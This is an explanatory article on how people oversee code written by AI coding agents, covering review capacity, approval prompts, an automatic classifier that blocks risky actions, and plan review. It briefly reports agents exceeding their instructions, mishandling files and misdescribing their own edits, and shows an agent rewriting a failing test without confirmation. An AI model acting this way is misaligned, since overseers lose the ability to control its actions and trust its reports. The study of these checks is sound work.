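# Human oversight of AI-generated code: plans, automated checks and the use of review time

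## How AI agents write code and when people check it

Human oversight of AI-generated code is the work people do to direct, check and correct software that AI models write. Some of this work happens before any code exists, when a developer sets limits or agrees on a plan, and some happens afterwards, when someone reads the result and decides whether to accept it. Coding agents now usually write this code. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read a codebase, edit files, run commands and respond to the results. Earlier assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, and the programmer saw every suggestion as it arrived. An agent takes a request in ordinary language and may return edits to a dozen files.

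Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the bottleneck has moved from getting a model to produce working code to understanding and verifying that code. Agents write code faster than people can read it. One proposed remedy is front-loading, which means spending human review time before the agent generates code instead of after. Whether that is a better use of that time depends on what a reviewer can learn at each stage.

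### One task, from request to merge

Take a small note-taking service in which pressing "delete" has, until now, destroyed a note at once. The team wants something more forgiving. A deleted note should disappear from search, only its owner should be able to restore it, and the service should erase it after 30 days. Written down and kept, those rules form a specification, a lasting statement of what the software must do, whichever change someone happens to be making. A developer can sharpen each rule into an acceptance criterion, a condition with a yes-or-no answer that finished work must meet: on day 31, for instance, the note is no longer in the database. (Whether "the database" includes last night's backup is exactly the sort of question the original wording leaves open.)

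The developer types a request for a recycle bin, with the three rules, into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, context, permissions and feedback. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, the standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder and its permissions. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list files. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

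In the note-taking service, the agent searches for the delete function, finds that it removes a row from the database, and reads the search code and the existing tests. It adds a "deleted on" date to each note, makes search skip any note that has one, writes a restore function and schedules a nightly job to erase notes that have been in the bin for 30 days. Then it runs the tests. One fails because it checks that a deleted note is removed from the database immediately, so the agent rewrites that test, adds several new ones and runs them all again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

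The agent has just edited the test oracle, which is whatever decides if the result of a test run is correct. It had a good reason, since the team did change its mind about deletion, but no person has confirmed that yet. The agent ends its turn with a message saying that deleted notes now go to a recycle bin. As Bolin points out, the main output is often the code on the developer's machine, so somebody who reads only the message describing the change has not yet reviewed that code.

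The developer, or the agent on the developer's instruction, now submits the work as a change, which is a set of edits proposed for a codebase. GitHub calls this a pull request, and some other tools call it a diff. Submitting a change starts continuous integration (CI), the service that runs automated checks on every proposed change. An automated check is a program that accepts or rejects code by a fixed rule. A type checker rejects code that supplies a date where a number belongs, a linter rejects patterns the team has banned, and a test runs the code and compares the outcome with an expected one. Some teams add a review agent, an AI model that looks for faults in a change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Finally, a human reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on them, waits for revisions and approves the change. Merging the change then adds it to the shared codebase, from which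 it is released to users.

Suppose the restore function checks that the user is logged in, but not that the user owns the note. The agent's tests pass because they all restore a note as its owner. The code also has no type errors and breaks no linter rules. If the reviewer misses the problem too, it becomes an escaped defect, a fault that passes every check and reaches users. Anyone with an account can then restore a stranger's deleted notes.

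### What code review is for

Catching faults like that was the most common main reason for reviewing code in a survey of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, reported by Bacchelli and Bird in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Finding defects ranked first for 44%, and code improvement, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code, ranked first for 39%. But of 570 review comments that the researchers classified, 29% concerned code improvement and 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors.

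Review also improves design, because a colleague may know a better way to do the job, and it spreads knowledge. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning without being prompted. For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced code review at Google. That employee's main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand, and finding bugs was welcome but secondary. Review also made it more likely that at least two people knew each part of the code, so the knowledge stayed when somebody left.

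Human review also establishes responsibility, because a merged change carries the approval of a named person whom colleagues can ask about it later. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a Linux distribution, require human review of every pull request, partly because a human must be responsible.

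One person reading a change used to serve all of these purposes at once. A review by an agent can serve some without the others. The agent may find the missing owner check, but no one on the team learns how the restore function works or takes responsibility for it. In Newman and colleagues' survey at a large software company in July and August 2026, 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Part of that shift may be design discussion happening later, since more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss a design with them less before submitting the code.

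Code review has mostly become lighter over time. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described formal inspections at IBM, in which a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester went through every piece of logic in sessions of at most two hours, solely to find errors. For systems software, one inspection took about 90 to 100 person-hours from overview to follow-up. Teams inspected the design before anyone coded it, and then inspected the code, because Fagan estimated that rework was 10 to 100 times less expensive when done early. Front-loading is therefore an old idea, although his ratio comes from a time when people did all the rewriting. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan recalled that when he arrived in software, people signed off requirements "when the deadline arrived, but rarely with a clear understanding" of them.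 This is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without examining it enough to find a fault. Inspection meetings proved too cumbersome for most organisations. Large open-source projects circulated changes by email until the late 2000s, dedicated review tools made the process somewhat more orderly, and GitHub built its own version around the pull request. By 2014–2016, when Sadowski and colleagues analysed 9 million reviewed changes at Google, the median change there was 24 lines long, one reviewer was usually enough, and the median review took under four hours.

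### Before, during and after the run

Reading a finished change is the most visible way to oversee an agent, but there are others. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight: control before the task, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers chose heavy users, 12 of whom worked with agents daily, and let them define oversight themselves. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Most of the sample therefore shared an employer with generous budgets and good tools. The researchers acknowledge that the fourfold division partly reflects their questions, because they asked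 explicitly about the time before, during and after a run, though participants separated planning from monitoring without being prompted. The study is good evidence that these practices exist and of how developers experience them, but not of how common they are among developers at large.

**Control before the task** means giving an agent its instructions and limits before it starts work. One developer kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the repository's file of base instructions "the most important asset" and said it needed constant maintenance. A third used the default settings. An instruction such as "every function that touches a note must check its owner" is only text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. Participants complained of agents going off on tangents. A permission is firmer because the harness enforces it. But permissions only limit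 which actions the agent can take, so it can still write a faulty restore function without exceeding any of them.

**Joint planning**, which the researchers call co-planning, produces a written plan for one particular change, describing what the agent intends to do and how before it starts. Developers questioned and revised these plans, split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial few lines themselves to guide the agent. One developer had seen an agent, left alone, make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later in another part.

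It is hard to know how much to spell out. A participant gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that route, when good code would have made the length of the stop a value that someone can change. The same mistake could easily happen with the recycle bin if the agent writes the number 30 directly into the erasure job and again into the text that users see. A plan can show such choices while they are still easy to change, if it is detailed enough to include them. A plan that contains only "add restore function" does not settle the question of ownership.

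**Monitoring during the run** was rare. Most participants never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly glanced. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that went on too long. One developer found that an agent failed to get back on track after being redirected, so it was more practical to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks explain the lack of monitoring. On production software, participants usually delegated work that took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to watch, and they could check the result directly. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred mainly in prototypes or among the most advanced users. If this hypothesis is right, longer runs should bring monitoring back, but they would make it even rarer if people skipped it because it is tedious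 and interventions fail. Seventeen interviews from mid-2025 are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Product design has since moved toward less human monitoring. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now starts interactive sessions by default in a mode where a classifier, a separate automatic filter, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the developer.

Participants talked most about **review afterwards**, and they did more of it when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues making integration decisions relied on somebody knowing how the code behaved. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo. Reviewing an agent's code was slow partly because developers had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written, and partly because they had to review it again after each correction,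 since the agent might have altered something else while fixing the fault. Agents also give reviewers more code to read than necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks drawn from real projects, Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the reference solutions.

The missing owner check is hard to find this way because the reader has to notice that a line is absent. Such omissions are not new. When inspectors examined a program at the insurer Aetna in 1975, Fagan reported, most of the logic errors they found were things missing from the design. When pressed for time, the developers in the 2025 interviews skimmed, treated the plan as a substitute for the code, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go, a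 programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

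## What people catch by reading code and approving actions

The faults a reviewer catches by reading a change depend on their capacity, which is the number of lines they can read attentively in an hour, and their miss rate, which is the share of faults they read without noticing. The reviewer of the recycle bin could overlook the missing owner check by never reaching the restore function, or by reading it and seeing nothing wrong. Faster agents put more pressure on reviewers' capacity, and they also raise the miss rate if reviewers respond by skimming.

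### How much code a person can read

One set of figures for how much code a person can review comes from SmartBear, a company that sold review software. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own account in AgileConnection, describes a ten-month study that ended in May 2006. Fifty Cisco developers used SmartBear's tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product before it entered the codebase. The tool recorded the lines, person-hours and defects in 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines in total. SmartBear advised reviewers to read about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

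These limits are based on defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines, which fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the figures do not measure how much reviewers missed. A very large change may consist mostly of renamed or moved code with few defects, and its defect density would then be low even if the reviewer missed nothing. The totals also imply an average review of 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large changes may account for that. The figures are best treated as a historical upper limit on review speed for code that colleagues wrote by hand.

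Suppose a developer who used to submit a few hundred lines a week starts using agents and now submits between 10,000 and 20,000. At a rough reading speed of 300 lines an hour, a colleague could read the old output in an hour or two. Reading the new output once would take 33 to 67 hours (10,000 ÷ 300 and 20,000 ÷ 300), which is most of a working week or well over one. At 500 lines an hour, the top of SmartBear's range, it would still take 20 to 40 hours. Corrections add to this time, as developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread the code after each one.

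These volumes are invented, and real ones may include tests, configuration and machine-made files that nobody would read closely. If faults are spread evenly through the code, the share a reviewer catches is the share of lines read multiplied by the share of faults noticed in those lines. A reviewer who has ten hours a week, enough for 3,000 lines, and notices 80% of the faults in them, probably a generous assumption, would catch 24% of the faults in 10,000 lines and 12% of those in 20,000. Perfect attention would only raise those figures to 30% and 15%, because most of the code would still go unread. Real faults cluster, so a reviewer who picks the right lines can do better than this.

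In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). This figure reflects the developers' opinions, as the researchers did not time anyone reading code. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, hasty and suspicious ones. About half of the respondents used agents daily, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

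They also asked how people check agents' code. The most common method was comparing the output against the requirements (63%), followed by inspecting the changed lines (56%) and trying to understand the approach behind them (53%). Only 38% reported relying on automated tests or CI, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. So most of these developers depended on their own reading, though they also believed that reading every line was no longer feasible. Large changes, or ones that touched many files, were difficult to review for 55%, and just 2% found that reviewing was generally not challenging.

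Many changes get no human reader. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. That research drew largely on a collection of public GitHub projects from 2025. Some of those pull requests may have been trivial, or somebody may have read them without recording it. When people do review AI-generated code, it can take longer than reviewing human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code that people wrote.

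### Faults that readers pass over

The miss rate is harder to estimate than capacity. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% said agents often gave them plausible but wrong output. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

This kind of over-trust is older than coding agents. In an experiment that Perry and colleagues published in 2023, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The experiment used an earlier generation of assistant, and participants were judging work they had helped to produce, so it does not measure how often reviewers over-trust an agent's finished change.

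A newer experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of believing that a machine wrote the code. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the original code before October 2021. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, with a date and a prompt, and rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages, but the length of their eye movements hardly changed. The researchers used this length as a proxy for thoroughness because long jumps suggest skipping.

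Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed and did not count how many faults anyone found. The experiment therefore provides evidence about attention but no miss rate. It suggests that a warning label makes people spend longer on code without changing how they read it. The prompt inside the label may have been more useful, since 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against.

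An explanation that comes with the code can also mislead reviewers. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. SmartBear considered whether authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers had checked only that the code matched them. After reading a sample of 300 such reviews, the company favoured the first possibility, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked beyond them. Agents now routinely describe their own changes, but it is less clear that writing the description makes an agent find its mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites evidence that agents occasionally misdescribe their edits.

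Reviewers also change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only comment. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

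The agents may instead have improved and deserved more approval. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality, but they did several checks. The typical change did not get smaller. In a model that included both the calendar date and the number of agent changes a person had already reviewed, the rise was linked to the reviewer's experience rather than the date. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This last comparison is limited evidence, since something about the human-written changes, or about who reviewed them, must have shifted too.

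The fall in comments may mean that people were inspecting less, as the researchers believe, but better code would also attract fewer comments, and reviewers naturally have less to say about changes they approve. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how varied, technically specific or actionable the comments were. The two papers are good evidence that familiarity with agents is associated with more approvals, but they don't measure how many additional faults got through.

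### Approving actions during a run

An agent can do damage before there is any finished code to read. It may run a command that deletes files or send data to an outside service, and neither action has to appear in the code change. Harnesses have traditionally handled this with approval prompts. Before running a command or changing a file, the agent pauses so the developer can see the proposed action and allow or refuse it.

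Approving an agent's actions requires a different judgment from reviewing its code. A reviewer can come back to a finished change, but a developer answering an approval prompt has to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of other work. Careful code review did not carry over to approvals in Wu and colleagues' survey. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within chance. The share of all respondents who often did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets such as passwords to 36% for using the internet and other outside tools.

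Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since many actions are routine. But developers who inspected the changed lines in code were also more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

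The frequency of approval requests is a large part of the problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people rarely notice a habit forming. However, 76.6% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

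Approval prompts often contain too little information for a good decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the recycle-bin agent asks to run a Python script to test the nightly erasure job, the prompt shows the script's name but not which database the script will connect to. If it connects to the live database, approving the test will erase real notes.

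*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows how both weaknesses contribute to accidents. It analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). Accident reports leave out the times when someone read a prompt and refused, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts work.

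Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove that users approve requests without checking them, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Measuring how often users miss harmful requests requires planting some that should be refused.

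*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

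The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because so many have been harmless. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because roughly 83% did so even early on. Perhaps they were already in the habit of approving requests without examining them, or could not tell what the command did. They may also have cared less because the files were not theirs, so developers protecting their own work might do considerably better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing prompts with auto mode, the classifier that now reviews most actions by default. On the same commands, the classifier blocked 89%. It stopped 800 that the tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Neither caught another 110.

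Many users were already skipping at least some approval prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The realistic alternative to the classifier was therefore often no check at all. But the engineering post reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and described switching to it as arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent is making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

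People can set rules beforehand to avoid the interruptions, but this helps only if they actually decide then what to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent activity in which the agent sometimes went beyond the request. The study concerned people without professional software backgrounds, so most participants were presumably closer to ordinary users than to developers. One condition asked for approval of each action, another used an automated reviewer, and a third let participants write their own rules about consequences such as spending or deleting. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the experiment, participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt during the run,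 and people then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily faulty, since the developer may simply want something else. But developers can at least judge a plan by knowing what they wanted, which is often not enough to judge a line of shell code.

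### What reading still catches

Neither approval prompts nor the classifier would have caught the missing owner check. According to Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without going through the classifier, because developers can review those edits later. Writing a faulty restore function is a permitted action, so a person or a tool has to examine the code itself to find the fault.

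Much of what people find by reading code would not show up in a test either. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius) classified 388 defects from nine industrial code reviews and 371 from 23 student ones. Three-quarters of them did not affect what the software visibly did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. People wrote that code before the current tools existed, but agents produce plenty of code with the same kinds of problems. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. When they interrupted a running agent, the most common reason was that it had misunderstood the task (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what they had requested (51%). Code with these problems can pass every test, particularly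 when the agent wrote the tests from the same misunderstanding.

*The End of Code Review (2026)* argues the opposite, that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of code review automatically and faster than people can. The claim is plausible for ordinary mistakes. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook bugs on every run, including an off-by-one error in page numbering. A second set of five functions broke conventions that a reader could not infer from the code. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days, where the industry convention was to use the actual number of days. Across four models from three families, detection rates for such faults ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

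The experiment had no human reviewers, and a person who had never worked in insurance would probably have missed the premium bug too. An informed reader has the advantage of knowing things that aren't in the repository. The recycle bin's 30-day rule could lead to a similar fault. Code that deletes the note from the database on day 31 but leaves it in last night's backup looks correct unless the reader remembers what the company promised its users about backups.

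## Reviewing the plan before code is written

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes how it will make a change and waits for approval before it edits anything. A developer who remembers what the company promised about backups can raise that promise while reviewing the plan.

### How plan mode works

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the usual planning sequence. The agent first explores the codebase without changing it. It reads the files that seem relevant, searches for other code that depends on them and runs commands to trace how data moves through the system. It then drafts a plan listing the files it intends to modify and how. Along the way it may ask about things it can't determine from the code, such as whether an administrator should be able to restore someone else's note.

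The developer reads the draft and usually replies in the chat with objections or corrections. The agent then revises the plan, which may take several rounds. Once the developer approves, the agent starts editing files and running tests as it would for any other request, with the plan as a long, detailed prompt. The plan therefore has to serve both the agent, which needs every file and command, and the developer, who mostly needs to know whether the proposal is good.

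### One false assumption

Suppose the note-taking service has grown and search no longer reads the database where the notes are stored. It reads a separate index, a copy of the text arranged for fast searching. Another program adds an entry to the index when a note appears in the database and removes the entry when the note disappears. The agent doesn't discover this, because it finds an old search function that still queries the database. Its plan for the recycle bin is short:

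1. Add a "deleted on" date to each note in the database.
2. Make the delete function set that date instead of removing the note.
3. Make the search function skip notes that have the date.
4. Add a restore function, for the note's owner only, that clears the date.
5. Add a nightly job that erases notes 30 days after the date.
6. Write tests for these changes and run them.

Step 3 depends on the unstated assumption that search reads the database. A deleted note now stays in the database, so its entry also stays in the index and the note keeps appearing in search results.

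A developer who spots this in the plan can correct it with one sentence. The agent rewrites step 3 so that deleting a note also removes its index entry, and step 4 so that restoring the note puts the entry back. The developer spends a few minutes typing the correction and rereading the plan.

If the developer notices the fault only when the code is finished, the agent has to undo its search change, alter the delete and restore functions and rewrite some tests. That may not take the agent long, but a person then has to reread the change. The tests may miss the fault, because a test that calls the old search function on a test database will pass. If the fault reaches users, they will find notes they thought they had deleted, and the team will have to remove the leftover entries from the index as well as fix the code.

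### The argument for front-loading

The case for spending review time on plans depends on four claims: many serious faults begin when an agent misreads what the developer wants or picks the wrong design; a reader can see those faults in a plan; reading the plan takes less time than reading the code; and the agent follows the plan when it writes the code.

The benefit shrinks quickly if several of these claims are only partly true. Suppose half of all serious faults begin in intent or design, 80% of those are visible in the plan, the reader notices half of the visible ones, and the agent carries out 90% of the resulting corrections. Plan review then prevents 18% of serious faults (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). These numbers are invented, and 18% might still justify ten minutes' reading. But a team that stopped reading code because it had reviewed the plan would need the figure to be much closer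 to 100%.

### What late fixes cost

Misread intent is common, and was the main reason developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave for interrupting an agent. The belief that such faults become far more expensive to fix the longer they remain long predates coding agents. A chart in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made it famous. For large projects, the chart shows the cost of a fix growing about a hundredfold before the software is delivered. Its data came from four companies in the 1970s, and Fagan's inspection paper supplied the figures for IBM.

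*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation of this effect led back to Boehm's book or his related work. One widely used table listed nine sources for the cost of late fixes, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

The researchers then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. A typical project took six or seven people a couple of months. All used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time in minutes and record when they introduced and removed each defect. The table gives the median time, in minutes, to find, fix and recheck a defect.

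| Where the defect arose | Earliest review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences within these rows was statistically significant. The only clear increase in the dataset was for defects that arose during project planning. These took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, a threefold increase and far less than a hundredfold one.

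This doesn't show that late faults are easy to fix in general. The data stop at delivery, so they exclude defects that reached users, and the researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones. The projects also followed an unusually careful method that removed 44% of their defects before coding, which may have left few of the worst ones to find later. Fix times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate increase, particularly for requirements defects found in integration or system tests. The slowest tenth of fixes for requirements defects took at least 42 minutes when the defect was found in an early review and at least 126 minutes when it was found in a system test.

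The index fault would probably first show up in an integration test, when the new code runs with the real search system. A median of 33 minutes instead of 13 is only a weak reason to catch it early, and agents have since made rewriting easier. A better reason to read the plan is that the fault might otherwise go unnoticed, since the tests pass and the finished code looks fine.

### What a reader can see in a plan

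Before building their own planning tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they used plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or meant to inspect the result. One of them read at most a page before accepting, and estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another had confirmed so many agent requests that they just pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the counts are weak evidence about developers in general, but the interviews show that people can approve a plan without scrutiny as easily as they can a shell command.

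Careful reading can also miss constraints that the plan doesn't mention. One interviewee had seen a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow, a restriction recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another pointed out that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". A reader who doesn't know about the search index will likewise find nothing wrong with step 3, and one who does still has to think of it while reading a line that looks reasonable.

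Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking tool Jira, tried plan approval at a larger scale. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system that Atlassian's engineers used on their own work. An engineer chose a task in Jira, and a planning model picked the relevant files and proposed a change to each. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for a new one. Once the engineer approved a plan, a second model wrote the code. HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of those plans (82%).

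HULA generated code for 376 tasks. Engineers opened pull requests for 95 of them, and 56 of those were merged, about 13% of the number of approved plans. Only 41% of the engineers surveyed agreed that the plan accurately matched the task description. In a separate trial on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, the planning model worked without human help and identified an average of 30% of the files that needed changing.

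The approval rate mostly measures how often engineers were willing to let HULA continue. Approving a plan carried little risk, since they would see the code before anyone else did. They could also edit the plan before approving it, so the rate doesn't measure the quality of the model's drafts. The low number of merges doesn't prove that the approved plans were bad, because HULA may have written poor code from a good plan, and engineers could move the generated code to their own branch and finish it there. Measuring how often people catch a faulty plan would require planted faults, like Anthropic's dangerous commands, and neither Takerngsaksiri and colleagues nor Felder and colleagues used any.

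Many experienced developers avoid the problem by writing the plan themselves. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience work with agents for 45 minutes each. Eleven were creating something new rather than only debugging. Of these, eight wrote their own plans, two revised plans that the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans made with an agent's help had 70 or more steps, but the developers never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

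The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers. Twenty-eight described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two as unsuitable. For high-level planning, such as the design of a whole project, 13 found agents suitable and 23 did not. For planning a single feature, six found them suitable and three did not, but too few people mentioned this to conclude much from the difference. For business logic and other work that needs knowledge of the field, two found agents suitable and 15 did not.

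Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents from people active on AI-related GitHub projects, and only about 6% of those they contacted replied. This group probably likes agents more than most developers do, which makes their doubts about agents as planners more convincing. The study is evidence that experienced developers want control of the design, but it did not compare the results of planned and unplanned work. A developer who writes the plan can include the search index from the start, while someone reviewing an agent's plan has to notice that the index is missing, which is the same difficulty as noticing a missing owner check in code.

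### Whether a better format improves review

Felder and colleagues designed their tool, Waypoint, to make an agent's plan easier to review. It displays the plan as a structured document inside the code editor. The developer can comment on a passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add an acceptance criterion, then send everything back to the agent in one round.

Sixteen developers tried Waypoint on Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them had worked on. Each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of either Claude Code or Codex, and the researchers varied which feature and which tool came first. The features were a recycle bin for bookmarks and a way for users to arrange their lists by hand. Participants stopped when they had accepted a plan they thought an agent could carry out alone.

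The researchers split the participants' comments and prompts into 137 separate points and sorted them by subject.

| What participants raised | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Required behaviour of the software | 15 | 7 |
| Implementation choices | 6 | 7 |
| Requests for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Requests for more detail | 8 | 3 |
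| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorsements | 8 | 0 |

Participants using Waypoint spent less effort on shaping the plan and more on what the software should do and how to check it. Part of the difference may come from the interface, whose control for adding criteria encourages people to add some. Participants were no more likely to challenge an implementation choice, and in seven of the 32 sessions they raised nothing.

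Nobody counted the faults in these plans, so more comments may not mean that reviewers caught more faults. The participants had never seen Karakeep's code before, so they could hardly supply the private knowledge that the index example depends on. Developers reviewing plans for their own systems might do better, or they might skim because the work is familiar.

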